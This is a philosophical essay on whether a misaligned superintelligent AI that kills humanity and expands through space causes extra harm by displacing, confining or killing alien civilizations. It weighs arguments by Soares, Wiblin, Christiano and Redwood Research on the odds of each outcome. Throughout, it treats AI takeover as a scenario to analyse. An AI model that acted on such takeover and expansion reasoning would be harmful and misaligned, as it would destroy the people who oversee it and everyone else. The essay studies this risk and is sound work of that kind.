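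Missiles can correct their aim as they approach, but they travel slower than light. One launched at 90 percent of the speed of light would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender can use a laser to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, after which it will almost certainly hit nothing. The push takes far less energy than the launch did. Invasion ships are at a greater disadvantage because they must brake before they arrive, which means pointing a bright exhaust at the defender for thousands of years.

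*Anders Sandberg on war in space*, an interview with Sandberg, who co-wrote the Fermi paradox paper, gives a nearer example of how distance makes a target safer. A missile fired at someone on Mars would take months to arrive, and they could move in the meantime.

According to this analysis, a civilization that spreads its population across moving habitats can survive even a surprise attack, and conquering it would take more resources than its galaxy is worth. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Neither the AI nor the aliens would then be able to take over the other's galaxies.

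The analysis is speculative and leaves out cyberattacks, subversion and weapons nobody has thought of. Wiblin adds that defence gets easier as distances grow, but this may not help much at the border between two territories. Even if each territory were hundreds of millions of light-years across, the nearest galaxies on either side would be only a few million light-years apart, which is roughly the case he analyses.

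The advantage also goes to settlers who have had time to prepare. If the AI and the aliens reached a galaxy at about the same time, they might fight over it from neighbouring stars, where targeting delays are years instead of millions of years. Such galaxies would be a small part of the AI's territory. For example, if the territory were a sphere with a radius of 200 million light-years and the disputed zone were a shell a million light-years deep, the zone would contain about 1.5 percent of the territory.

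Finnveden's estimate of the recovered share assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it, which makes an AI's gains permanent but also limits them to galaxies no one has settled. A commenter on the EA Forum post who applied his figures noted this assumption and did not know what would happen without it. If attack were easier, the side with more galaxies would tend to win. An AI surrounded by older and larger civilizations would lose its territory, so the displacement would be temporary. A large AI might instead take galaxies that aliens had already settled, and then the estimates of *q* would leave out much of the harm.

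Soares also expects borders to be mostly peaceful. In his 2022 essay, he reasons that civilizations spanning many galaxies will all have reached the highest possible level of technology by the time they meet. He doubts that either side will be able to destroy the other using few resources, and expects both to get more of what they want by trading than by fighting a long war. Humans often fight when a deal would leave both sides better off, but Soares argues that ways of finding such deals are a kind of technology, which ambitious species will develop because it is useful.

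He was writing about aliens meeting humans who had a well-aligned AI, but he says his conclusion does not depend on what either side ultimately wants. It should therefore also hold for a misaligned AI. Wiblin gives the example of a paperclip maximizer, which would make fewer paperclips by invading its neighbours than by converting and defending its own galaxy. An AI that valued the aliens' destruction for its own sake might attack anyway. A Nautilus magazine article on the prospects of alien war raises one deterrent, that neighbouring civilizations might see the aggression and join the battle. Their help could take millions of years to arrive.

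Shipping ordinary goods between galaxies would make little sense, but the AI and the aliens could exchange discoveries, or promises about how each would behave inside its own borders. For example, the aliens might offer the AI something in return for not harming anyone it finds in its territory.

If the border stays peaceful, the AI kills no one in the mature civilization but leaves it with less space. By Finnveden's averages, aliens as a whole would lose about one in 28 of the galaxies they would otherwise have held. The AI's nearest neighbours would lose much more, and distant civilizations would lose nothing.

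Even the neighbours' loss might not make any individual poorer. If the aliens had planned to divide new galaxies among those already alive, each of them gets less. But if they had planned to fill the galaxies with new people, the AI prevents those people from being born, and those already alive have as much as they would have had anyway.

### Meeting a young civilization

A young civilization has none of these defences. It lives in a single planetary system, on bodies whose orbits anyone could predict for millions of years, and it can't deflect a fast missile. Wiblin describes humanity today as being in this position. Even without attacking, the AI could freeze the aliens' planet by surrounding their star with machines that collect its light. The AI in Soares's parable does something similar when it takes stars apart for its own use.

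Few young civilizations would exist when the AI arrived. Suppose, for illustration, that in every hundred galaxies, one such civilization arises per billion years and lasts a million years, usually without leaving home. A territory of a million galaxies would then produce 10,000 young civilizations in a billion years, but only about ten would exist at any time. If each had as many members as humanity, the AI would kill ten times as many aliens as humans.

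An expanding AI might spare the aliens, though. The best-developed argument for this comes from a debate about whether a misaligned AI would kill all humans. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even one that cared very little about human survival might accept the delay.

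Sparing aliens should set the AI back even less than sparing humans would. The AI starts on Earth, so a delay here holds up everything that follows. Its probes can go around a distant inhabited star system with almost no delay, because the galaxy has a hundred billion stars.

It is harder to explain why the AI would care at all. In the comments under Soares's 2023 post, Christiano argued that humans care a little about the preferences of whatever weak creatures happen to exist, such as cows. Humans are the only minds of this sort anyone has seen, so he thought we shouldn't be very confident that AIs would lack any such concern. A concern this general would extend to aliens.

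Soares found the idea underdefined, and doubted that even well-meaning humans could easily give power and wisdom to very alien minds in a way that turned out well for them. Another commenter replied that anyone worried about this could leave the aliens alone. That seems right, and the aliens would survive if their planet were left alone. But an AI's concern might be much narrower than the kind Christiano describes. Its training data are full of human behaviour, which could leave it with some attachment to humans in particular, and they contain only fiction and speculation about aliens.

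Caring slightly about something does not necessarily mean giving it a small share of one's resources. *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, is about this distinction. A comment under the Redwood notes gives an example in which an AI counts killing one human as a loss of 1 and using one star as a gain of 1,000. The loss from killing eight billion people would far exceed the gain from using the solar system, so the AI lets them live but gives them no more than they need.

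Now suppose the AI assigns a value of 1 to an entire alien species and 1,000 to each additional star. It cares about the aliens slightly, but it would destroy them to take their star. It would do this even if it already had a trillion stars, because one more would still be worth more to it than the aliens.

A participant in the LessWrong thread accepts that some motivations would make an AI kill aliens and use their matter for something it liked better, even if it would lose almost nothing by sparing them. But the participant thinks other motivations are common, at least among humans, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill aliens for their resources if they lost so little by leaving them alone. This is a sensible point about humans, most of whom treat killing as different from failing to create a life. It is much less clear whether an AI would make the same distinction,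 and the small sacrifice involved in sparing aliens is not evidence that it would.

Redwood Research also lists ways in which an AI's slight concern for humans could fail to save them. The AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, it might be racing other AIs to expand, or it might never get round to such a tiny priority. Impatience and racing seem less of a problem for aliens, because bypassing a star takes so little time. Neglect seems more of a problem, because the AI would have to equip its probes to recognize unfamiliar forms of life and keep them doing so for hundreds of millions of years.

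The AI might also spare the weak because others would reward it for doing so. Redwood Research suggests that aliens whom the AI later meets could compensate it for having kept humans alive. Mature civilizations could make the same offer on behalf of young ones. The commenter who gave the numerical example sees only about a 5 to 10 percent chance that dealings with aliens would give an AI a reason to care about humans. Such a deal would work only if many aliens wanted a particular species to survive and did not consider a trillion happy beings elsewhere an adequate substitute.

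Redwood Research gives about a 70 percent chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive and that this would be enough to protect them from its industrial expansion. The same commenter would put no more than 10 to 15 percent on the AI caring even a little. Both figures are rough guesses about humans. The chance for aliens should probably be lower under either set of assumptions, because aliens don't benefit from whatever an AI learned about humans in training, though it is hard to say how much lower.

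Survival might also be worth less to the aliens than it sounds. Redwood Research notes that an AI with only a slight motive to spare people might still boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter. An AI would also have reason to confine a young alien civilization to its home system, because otherwise a rival could develop inside the AI's territory. The aliens would then have one star instead of the many galaxies they might have settled. The AI would give up little by sparing them because it would keep everything else, and their descendants would lose almost as much space as if it had killed them.

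### Taking empty systems

Most of the star systems the AI reaches would have no civilization in them. Aliens from elsewhere would have settled some of these later, and new intelligent species would eventually have evolved in others. Leaving aside any animals that live in these systems, the AI would harm no one who exists when it arrives and would only prevent what would have happened later.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* raises the most extreme case. If humans are the first intelligence to emerge, they might kill all future aliens or prevent them from ever existing, which the paper counts as a different type of global catastrophe. Any settlers from Earth who used every planet they reached would have this effect, even without malice or a misaligned AI.

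The aliens who would never be born could greatly outnumber those the AI killed. In the illustration above, the AI would find ten young civilizations in its million galaxies, but 10,000 more would have arisen there over the following billion years. This loss would remain even if the AI spared everyone it met, because concern for existing weak creatures does not protect those that do not exist yet. The AI could spare existing aliens by leaving their stars alone, but to protect everyone who might evolve later, it would have to leave a large part of its territory unused.

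### Whose loss counts

Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when someone never exists. On a total view, the better outcome is the one with more welfare, added up over everyone who ever lives. So if the aliens would have had good lives, it is a loss on this view when the AI kills them, makes them poorer or prevents them from being born. On a person-affecting view, an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Killing aliens or making them poorer is bad for them, but preventing an alien from ever existing makes nobody worse off.

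Displacement requires only that aliens lose stars they would have used. On a person-affecting view, however, an AI that takes empty galaxies harms nobody by taking them. On this view, the AI can still be worse than a pandemic if it finds and destroys young civilizations, or takes space that living members of a mature civilization would have enjoyed. If it finds no one and has no neighbours in range, the two catastrophes are equally bad.

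The philosopher Derek Parfit described a difficulty for person-affecting views that he called the non-identity problem. Imagine that a country decides to use up its natural resources. People live somewhat better for two centuries, but later generations live much worse, though their lives are still worth living. The decision also changes who meets whom and when they have children. After enough generations, no one alive would have existed if the country had conserved its resources. So the decision is not worse for any of them, yet it seems bad because of how they have to live.

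Most of the aliens whom the AI seems to make poorer are in the same position. When light from its expansion reaches a neighbouring civilization, the aliens there change their plans, and soon different aliens are born than would have been otherwise. A million years later, the civilization has fewer galaxies than it would have had, but its members are not worse off, because without the AI they would never have existed. The same is true of the distant descendants of a young civilization that the AI confines to its home system, though the generation alive at the time loses its prospects.

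A strict person-affecting view therefore counts less harm than it first appears to. It includes only the aliens who die and the losses to aliens who were already alive when the AI began to affect their world. The second group could still be large if members of mature civilizations live for billions of years, as digital minds might, but if they live for a few centuries, it is tiny compared with everyone who comes later.

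Parfit thought the problem showed that a choice can be bad without being bad for any particular person. He suggested that when the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle explains what is wrong with using up the country's resources, and it also counts against an AI that leaves an alien society poorer but no smaller. The principle does not cover an AI that takes a million galaxies, because that changes how many aliens ever live. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit admitted he had not found a satisfactory principle for such cases.

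The non-identity problem is thus a reason to doubt strict person-affecting views, but it doesn't prove that never-born aliens count in full. However, many people who think human extinction would be especially terrible already count the lives that future humans would have had as part of the loss. To be consistent, they would need a further reason to ignore aliens who never come to exist, such as a special tie to humanity or a belief that the aliens' lives would be bad.

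### Whether aliens have a claim to galaxies they have not reached

The AI could also wrong aliens by taking what belongs to them. A young civilization has a strong claim to its own star, because its members already depend on it. It is much less obvious that they have any claim to a galaxy a billion light-years away that they have never seen.

John Locke argued that people can come to own unowned things by working on them. On this view, whoever settled a galaxy first would own it, even an AI. But Locke added that people should leave enough, and as good, for others. An AI that takes everything within reach fails this condition, and so does any civilization that keeps expanding until it runs into another one. Applied strictly, the condition would rule out most of the alien expansion that the argument treats as a loss.

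It is also unclear which aliens would have a claim to a galaxy that the AI reached first. Several civilizations might be able to reach it, and the one that would otherwise have arrived first may not have evolved yet. Aliens who have already sent probes towards the galaxy have a somewhat better claim because they have spent resources on getting there, but people who lose a race do not usually have a right to the prize.

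A different approach is to give every civilization a fair share, regardless of who arrives first. Soares thinks fairness may turn out to be one of the major things humans value for its own sake, and that some of the good of meeting aliens could come from their getting a just fraction of the universe. Under this approach, aliens could object to an AI or a human civilization that took far more than its share, even if every galaxy it took was empty. It also seems to follow that the AI is entitled to a share of its own, unless something about it disqualifies it.

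One commenter under the EA Forum post offers a reason to leave space for aliens based on evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that one's own choice is evidence about what similar reasoners far away will choose. If humans put extra effort into preventing disasters that would take resources from other civilizations, others are more likely to be doing the same, and some of the resources they protect would go to civilizations whose values humans share. This reason applies even if the aliens we leave space for have no right to it and their values don't resemble ours. People who think that only the effects of their own acts should guide them will not find it persuasive.

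Wiblin says that whether it would be good for humans and their descendants to take over the galaxy depends on whether they would do better than whatever civilization might come along later, not on any claim of ownership. We can apply the same test to the AI.

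## Why evolved aliens might use the resources better than the AI

To apply this test to the AI, we have to compare a species that evolved around another star with a superintelligent machine that people built and lost control of, and nobody has observed either. Soares makes the fullest case for preferring the aliens in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, his 2022 essay ranking futures under different kinds of minds. He thinks an evolved species would probably share some of humanity's concerns, while an AI built with anything like current methods would share almost none.

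### Seven kinds of future

Rob Bensinger asked Soares to sort possible futures into seven bins. Each bin describes what happens to the part of the universe reachable from Earth, up to the borders of any advanced alien civilization.

- Strong Utopia: at least 95 percent of the future's potential value comes about.
- Weak Utopia: more than 5 percent is lost, but the result is at least as good as filling the region with glorious human civilizations, where people fulfil much more of their potential and far fewer bad things happen for no reason.
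- Pretty Good: worse than that, but at least as good as filling the region with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022.
- Conscious Meh: worse than Pretty Good but no worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience.
- Unconscious Meh: the same, but with little or no conscious experience.
- Weak Dystopia: worse than empty space.
- Strong Dystopia: about as bad as physically possible.

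Soares then gave odds for four cases. In the first, humans succeed in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. In the second, they never develop superintelligence. In the third, a random alien species that has already aligned its own AI arrives tomorrow and takes over the region. (He guesses that a third of advanced species fail to align their AI and destroy themselves.) In the fourth, humans build a misaligned superintelligence.

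For the aliens, his odds from Strong Utopia down to Strong Dystopia are 1 : 1 : 40 : 20 : 25 : 5 : about 0. These add up to 92, so the chance of a Pretty Good future is 40/92, or 43 percent. For the misaligned AI, his odds of Conscious Meh to Unconscious Meh are 1 : 9, with about 0 for everything else. "About 0" means more than zero but less than half a percent. The table shows all four cases as rounded percentages.

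| Outcome | Humans with aligned superintelligence | Humans without superintelligence | Aliens with aligned superintelligence | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | about 100 | 3 | 1 | about 0 |
| Weak Utopia | about 0 | 15 | 1 | about 0 |
| Pretty Good | about 0 | 21 | 43 | about 0 |
| Conscious Meh | about 0 | 15 | 22 | 10 |
| Unconscious Meh | about 0 | 42 | 27 | 90 |
| Weak Dystopia | about 0 | 3 | 5 | about 0 |
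| Strong Dystopia | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Soares estimates that about 46 percent of the alien futures are Pretty Good or better and about 5 percent are worse than nothing. He gives the AI only a negligible chance of reaching Pretty Good. He calls these numbers very rough, unstable and off-the-cuff, and expects that some of them would turn out to be inconsistent if he thought about them longer.

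The odds also depend on judgements about what is valuable, so two people could agree about what aliens would build and still fill in the table differently. One commenter under the essay thought the chance of a Strong Utopia depended heavily on whether value keeps growing as happiness is added. If it does, the commenter would give a Strong Utopia less than a 1 percent chance in every case. If the returns diminish fast enough, 10²⁰ slightly conscious people on heroin for a million years might supply 95 percent of all possible value, and the commenter would give even a default superintelligence more than a 10 percent chance of a Strong Utopia.

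Because the bins only rank futures, we need a further assumption to get an average. Suppose an alien future that is Pretty Good or better is worth 1, either kind of Meh is worth 0, and a Weak Dystopia is worth −*D*. The average alien future is then worth (42 − 5*D*)/92, which is positive if a Weak Dystopia is less than 8.4 times as bad as a Pretty Good future is good. A Weak Dystopia could be worse than that, since the bin covers everything from slightly worse than empty space to just short of the worst thing possible.

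On the other hand, the best futures may be worth far more than 1. If a Strong Utopia is worth 1,000, its 1 in 92 chance adds about 11 to the average, while the 43 percent chance of a Pretty Good future adds less than half a point. The case for aliens would then depend mostly on a rare outcome, and nobody can tell by intuition whether its probability is 1 in 92 or 1 in 900.

### What evolution leaves behind

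Soares's preference for aliens over a misaligned AI is justified only if evolution gives other species some of our concerns, training doesn't give those concerns to an AI, and sharing them with us does more good than harm.

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet people want many other things. Yudkowsky explains why in *Thou Art Godshatter*. Working out how a trait affects reproduction takes very abstract reasoning, and nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Our ancestors instead evolved many simpler motives, such as hunger and affection, that tended to lead to surviving children in the conditions of the time.

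Soares calls such motives "shatterings" of the original target, which is success at reproducing over many generations. He expects every alien species to have its own set, but all the sets would come from that same target. Parents who neglect helpless young leave few descendants on any planet. Young animals can practise useful skills by playing, and a raccoon that fiddles with a sealed container sometimes gets a meal. So aliens might value something that humans would recognize as care, play or discovery, even if the details seemed bizarre.

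Evolution can also favour cooperation. A comment under *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment*, drawing on work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, points out that genes spread geographically, so animals tend to meet others with similar strategies. Suppose helping lowers an animal's fitness by 1 unit and raises its partner's by 3. If animals meet at random, helpers always do worse than non-helpers by 1 unit. But if animals meet their own type half the time and meet at random otherwise, helpers are 50 percentage points more likely than non-helpers to receive help. This gives them an average advantage of 1.5 units, which outweighs the 1 unit they lose by helping. The same calculation applies to aliens if their offspring usually live near their parents.

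Soares also says that aliens are more likely than trained AIs to have something like a genome that is separate from their brains' wiring and much smaller. He doesn't explain in detail why this matters, but a small genome can presumably supply only rough drives and must leave the rest to learning, whereas training adjusts an AI's connections directly. He adds that aliens are more likely to have been shaped by the constraints of living in a society.

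*The selfish machine*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues instead that natural selection is brutally competitive and tends to produce selfish, aggressive creatures, with altruism appearing only under certain conditions. People who fear AI may therefore be projecting their own evolved vices onto a machine that didn't evolve through natural selection.

This is a fair warning against assuming that evolved minds are gentle. But whether displacement makes things worse depends on what each side would build with the galaxies. A peaceful AI might fill them with titanium cubes, when even a quarrelsome species might have filled them with lives its members enjoyed.

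### What training leaves behind

Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network so that it does slightly better on chosen tasks. They might choose games or puzzles that they hope require intelligence. An AI can acquire odd motives during this training. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that ends up wanting 200 different things, including an inhuman kind of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly. Like many human motives, these would be left over from useful habits, but the AI would have developed those habits through very different work.

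Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could explore without enjoying it. They are answering the objection that any intelligent system might be curious, since it has to explore. A person might dig up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity and find treasure. An AI could learn how often such digging turns up something valuable, then dig whenever the likely find is worth the effort, without any delight in discovery. Similarly, a chess player can protect pawns when this helps to win, without becoming fond of them.

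Whether an AI values novelty in itself could make an enormous difference to what it does with its galaxies. Suppose its goal is to consume tasty cheesecake and it has a billion galaxies. It might spend a million years and one entire galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once further improvements became negligible, it would make the best cheesecake over and over in all the other galaxies until the end of time. Its goal would require no more exploration, whereas a species that loved novelty for its own sake would keep trying new things.

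Yudkowsky and Soares admit that AI systems might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, so an AI could still end up curious. If their argument is right, this is less likely, and it is even less likely that the AI would value the particular human form of curiosity.

*Human Values Are Contingent* argues that social aliens could develop empathy in the way humans probably did. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was probably for each to use their own brain as a template. Imagining another person's feelings makes us feel some of them ourselves, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. Social aliens could use the same shortcut, because their brains would resemble one another's. An AI that has to predict humans starts without toes, pain or a humanlike brain, so it has to build its model of them from scratch.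 Current systems do learn from vast amounts of human writing, but as a reply under Soares's 2022 essay points out, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would also be excellent at predicting people, without caring about them.

If evolution produces the overlap, developers might try to imitate it, perhaps by putting many AIs in a big pen and rewarding those that proliferate. Soares expects this to achieve almost nothing, and he thinks these AIs would kill us too. They would still be built very differently from animals, he argues, and the designers would get many details of the pen wrong.

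### How much the accidents of human history matter

Many of these arguments also count against aliens. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares says that early humans could have won allies without caring about them, for instance by earning a reputation for honesty or by having minds that others could easily read. He is arguing against the hope that training will make an AI kind, but a species on another planet could also have won allies without caring about them. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a page of the book's supplement, calls fun a contingent fact of human biology and ancestry, and if that is right, we should be less confident that aliens have fun.

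Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. *Human Values Are Contingent* describes aliens who were already good at mathematics when they began to form large groups. Such aliens might have evolved exact instincts about kinship, with one level of loyalty to someone who shares 50 percent of their ancestry and another to someone who shares 12.5 percent, and never developed a warmth that could extend to anyone, related or not. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened but not shocked to find that only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders. They still think such care is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI trained only to solve artificial problems and predict text.

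In the comments under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano summarized their view as giving aliens perhaps a 5 percent chance of being nice and AI systems about 0. He found it pretty unconvincing. He thought a list of accidents behind human kindness shows only that we shouldn't infer too much from the human case, and that a chance of about 0 for AI requires assuming from the start that kindness is a very strange thing for a mind to have.

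This dispute also affects the case for aliens, which depends on the accidents mattering a moderate amount. If minds become kind easily, an AI might too, and the aliens would have less of an advantage. If kindness requires something close to human history, hardly any aliens would be kind either. Aliens would still be better than the AI on average, since a 1 percent chance of kindness is better than none, but the AI would usually displace aliens no kinder than itself.

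Aliens could use the resources well even if they weren't kind to outsiders, since open extinction leaves no humans for them to mistreat. Aliens who cared only about their own kin could still fill the region with descendants who lived well, and such care is probably much more common than universal kindness. This helps explain why Soares expects only a minority of species to be friendly but rates nearly half of the alien futures Pretty Good or better. He is also willing to count some civilizations without conscious experience as good, so someone who thinks only experience matters should put the figure lower.

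Even if alien values partly overlap with ours, advanced technology might undo that overlap. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares warns against taking comfort in an AI that cares about something close to goodness or art, because the best way to satisfy a goal often lies at an extreme, where similar concepts no longer apply to the same things. Aliens with superintelligence could also push their goals to extremes. An alien form of play that looked familiar on its home planet might no longer resemble anything we value once it filled a galaxy.

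Soares guesses that evolved aliens would be better than paperclip maximizers, but says he could easily be wrong. Humans are a long way from wanting to fill the universe with vats of genes, but he doesn't know how much of that was luck. Some alien species may want something that simple.

### Shared concerns can also make a future worse

A mind that cares about nothing we care about is unlikely to make anything wonderful or horrible on purpose. Soares expects species that evolved consciousness to have goals involving conscious states, which can be much better or much worse than no experience at all. He therefore expects the best and worst futures created by nonhuman minds to come from conscious aliens. He spreads his odds for the alien futures over six bins and puts nearly all his odds for the AI futures in two.

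He admits that a random alien world could be worse on average than a random AI world for this reason. Humans are the only example available, and some humans are sadists. He guesses that overlap helps more than it hurts and that conscious, sadistic aliens are fairly rare, but he offers little argument for this.

Creatures with feelings usually want pleasant ones for themselves and those they love, so aliens with feelings would probably use much of their wealth to produce them. But this would not help the creatures they farm, rule or ignore, just as humans' love for their children does not help the animals in factory farms.

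Even a slight overlap between an AI's values and human values could make its future worse. A commenter under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked why an AI with a one-in-a-trillion concern for weak creatures couldn't have an equally slight taste for power over others, or for watching its enemies suffer. A commenter under the 2022 essay gave misaligned AI a 30 percent chance of a Weak Dystopia, 60 percent of Unconscious Meh and 10 percent of Conscious Meh. The commenter reasoned that developers often train AI on targets that mean something to humans but are not what humans really value.

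Someone who accepts these odds has to give up the claim that training produces almost no overlap, but they have a stronger reason to think the AI is worse than a pandemic. A substantial chance of a Weak Dystopia and almost no chance of anything good would probably make the AI's future worse than empty space on average. If so, the AI would be a worse catastrophe than the pandemic even if no aliens existed.

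### Why Soares would not leave the galaxies to aliens

Soares ranks futures from best to worst as those of humans with aligned superintelligence, humans without it, a random alien species, and a misaligned AI. For each species, he considers what its members would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, which Yudkowsky calls their coherent extrapolated volition. Soares's vague intuition is that value falls by a large factor at each step, and he guesses that this holds even after excluding aliens who are sadists or resemble paperclip maximizers.

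Despite this ranking, the table gives humans without superintelligence a 39 percent chance of a future that is Pretty Good or better, compared with 46 percent for aliens, because Soares expects such humans to lose the region. He gives a 50 percent chance that aliens overpower them, a 30 percent chance that an AI built by aliens does, and a 20 percent chance that the humans keep control. If nobody interfered, his odds would give these humans about an 82 percent chance of a Weak Utopia or better, compared with 2 percent for aliens.

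He thinks aliens fall so far short because a good future has to meet many separate demands, and a species with a different history is unlikely to meet them all. A reply in the comments compares capturing even 1 percent of the future's value to getting the first 999 digits of a 1,000-digit combination right. If that comparison is accurate, a 1 percent chance that aliens would produce a Strong Utopia may be too high an estimate.

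Soares thinks it would probably be good for humanity to meet aliens, even though humans would then have less space. He suggests that much of the value of alien civilizations might come from their interaction with ours. One commenter objected that humans with the whole region to themselves could create aliens by simulating evolution, then share the galaxies with the ones they liked best. Both scenarios require humans to be there, so if humans are extinct, we can count only what the aliens would achieve without us when we compare them with the AI.

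This makes the alien future a poor substitute for a human one. Suppose a friendly human future is worth 100, an alien future 1 and the AI's 0, and suppose aliens would recover two-thirds of the region. If humanity died out now, the region would be worth 0.67 on average. If humanity survived and built superintelligence, the region would be worth 100 times the chance of a friendly future. Surviving is better as long as that chance is above 0.67 percent, or about 1 in 150. Soares is pessimistic about alignment, but even someone very pessimistic could think the chance is higher than that.

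The conclusion depends on the large gap in value between human and alien futures. If the alien future were worth 90, humanity would need a 60 percent chance of a friendly future for its survival to leave the region better off. This calculation leaves out the deaths of everyone alive today.

Soares has another reason to reject letting humanity die in the hope that aliens will use the resources. If the nearest aliens are 500 million light-years away, he says, our death would entirely waste the fuel of the stars in a sphere of that radius. That claim seems too strong if the aliens keep expanding. They would reach Earth in little more than 500 million years if they travelled at close to the speed of light, and most of the stars would still be shining, so only some of the fuel would be wasted.

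He thinks humanity has an alternative to both dying and building a misaligned AI. He wants people to delay superintelligence until they know how to align it, and then build it. Even if they waited a few thousand years, they would lose almost none of the reachable galaxies.

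## Why alien settlement might be no better

When Soares gave alien futures a 46 percent chance of being Pretty Good or better, he assumed a species that had already aligned its own superintelligence. The settlers who actually arrive might instead be machines that killed their makers, creatures with no inner life, or colonists who care about little except reaching the next star. Even kind and sentient aliens might fill their galaxies with something humans would find worthless. If one of these possibilities almost always held, an AI from Earth would destroy nothing of value by keeping the aliens out, and the argument's fourth premise would fail.

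### Aliens may lose their galaxies to their own AI

If an alien-built misaligned AI would have taken Earth's region, the AI from Earth only replaces one runaway machine with another.

Soares says he has little argument for his guess that a third of advanced species destroy themselves this way. He thinks alignment is hard but not extremely hard, and he suspects that a fair number of species reach our level of technology with more intelligence or better coordination than humans have. A hive mind, for example, wouldn't need to rush. He would have guessed lower than a third, but humans, the only such species he can observe, seem determined to destroy themselves.

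His odds for humans without superintelligence give a similar figure. Those humans lose the region to evolved aliens 50 percent of the time and to an alien-built AI 30 percent of the time, so AIs account for 30/80, or 37.5 percent, of alien takeovers. If the evolved aliens have a 46 percent chance of a future that is Pretty Good or better, and the AIs have almost no chance of one, the overall chance after an alien takeover is 50/80 × 46 percent, or about 29 percent.

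If misaligned AIs would hold some share of alien territory, and would use it exactly as well as an AI from Earth, the expected loss from displacement is lower by that share than if every species kept control. On Soares's figures, it falls by three-eighths. It would fall by nine-tenths if nine species in ten lost control, and it would disappear only if practically every species that reached space had lost control first.

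If humans build a misaligned AI, that is evidence that alignment is hard for every species, which is a reason to put *p* higher than Soares does. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard, so that 90 percent of species fail, or easy, so that 10 percent do. Before knowing the outcome on Earth, we should expect half of all species to fail. If humans fail, the hard case becomes nine times as likely as the easy one, and the expected failure rate elsewhere rises to 82 percent. The chance of a Pretty Good future or better after an alien takeover would then be about 8 percent instead of 29. The effect is weaker if humans would fail for reasons particular to them, such as unusually poor coordination.

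Even a species that refused to build superintelligence could lose its galaxies to someone else's AI, just as humans could. If alignment were nearly impossible, misaligned AIs could end up controlling most of the universe, even if some species were wise.

The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced civilization we meet is likely to be an artificial general intelligence. He expects AI on Earth to start improving itself, and a single superintelligence to take control of the planet within about forty years of emerging. That system would then spread through the galaxy, perhaps after millions of years. If Earth is typical, the same should happen elsewhere. This argument gives a reason to expect machines, but not necessarily misaligned ones. A species might build a superintelligence that carries out its wishes, or gradually turn itself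 into digital minds. Both outcomes would count as alien settlement without raising *p*.

### Aliens without experiences

A being is sentient if it has subjective experiences. Soares puts the chance that many advanced alien species are sentient, rather than few, at 25 to 33 percent (odds of 1:3 or 1:2). This estimate assumes that he isn't badly wrong about how consciousness works, and he thinks there is about a one in four chance that he is. If we allow for that and assume nothing about how likely aliens are to be sentient if he is wrong, the overall chance that sentience is common could be anywhere from 19 to 50 percent.

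Soares argues that something can steer the world powerfully without experiencing anything. He imagines a time machine that produces a random series of actions, checks whether the universe has filled with paperclips, and starts again if it hasn't. The history it ends with would contain factories, space probes and strong defences, as if a brilliant mind had planned them, but the machine does no planning and feels nothing. An alien species would work very differently, so the example doesn't show that a species could build starships without experience.

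Evolution might still produce experience in most intelligent species. Soares doubts this because he thinks human consciousness depends on a fairly accidental feature of our history, and he warns against inferring consciousness from familiar behaviour. Suppose that what mattered morally was silently telling yourself "I sneezed" after every sneeze, and that all your friends reported doing so. Dogs sneeze for the same evolutionary reasons as people, but sneezing clears the nose whether or not a silent remark follows, so a dog's sneeze is poor evidence that the dog makes the remark. Similarly, an alien might pull its limb out of a fire without having whatever makes human pain matter.

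*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum, contains some evidence on the other side. One participant believes that octopuses are conscious. The last ancestor they shared with vertebrates was a worm with a very basic nervous system. Either consciousness arose more than once on Earth, or that worm already had it, in which case about a thousand nerve cells may be enough. The participant was discussing AI, but the point applies more directly to aliens, since they evolve too. It won't persuade someone who doubts that octopuses are conscious, and Soares's warning about behaviour applies to octopuses as well. But anyone who accepts that they are conscious should probably give better odds than 1:3.

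Sentience also may not be the only thing that matters. Soares guesses that the most common kind of alien is unconscious but has a complex mind, a long history and a strange culture, and that humans would still regard it as kin. He finds it plausible that people would, on reflection, strongly prefer a universe of such creatures to an empty one. Part of the appeal is that they might make fascinating neighbours, which would not matter after open extinction. Their history and culture would remain, but thoughtful people disagree about whether those have value when nobody experiences them.

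Someone who thinks that only experience matters should therefore lower Soares's 46 percent by removing the unconscious civilizations that he counts as good. Multiplying the figure by a quarter or a third would be wrong, because it already accounts for many aliens having no experiences. If such civilizations made up half of his Pretty Good futures, removing them would lower the figure to 24 percent, and allowing for alien-built AIs would lower it to 15 percent. Alien settlement would be no better than the AI on this ground only if experience were all that mattered and hardly any species had it.

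### Selection for expansion

Aliens who keep control of their AI could still come to hold different values as they spread. Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) argues that some values lead to more expansion than others, so we should expect whoever ends up with the most space to hold values that favor expansion. Colonists who want to spread for its own sake will probably settle more systems than those who worry about polluting space.

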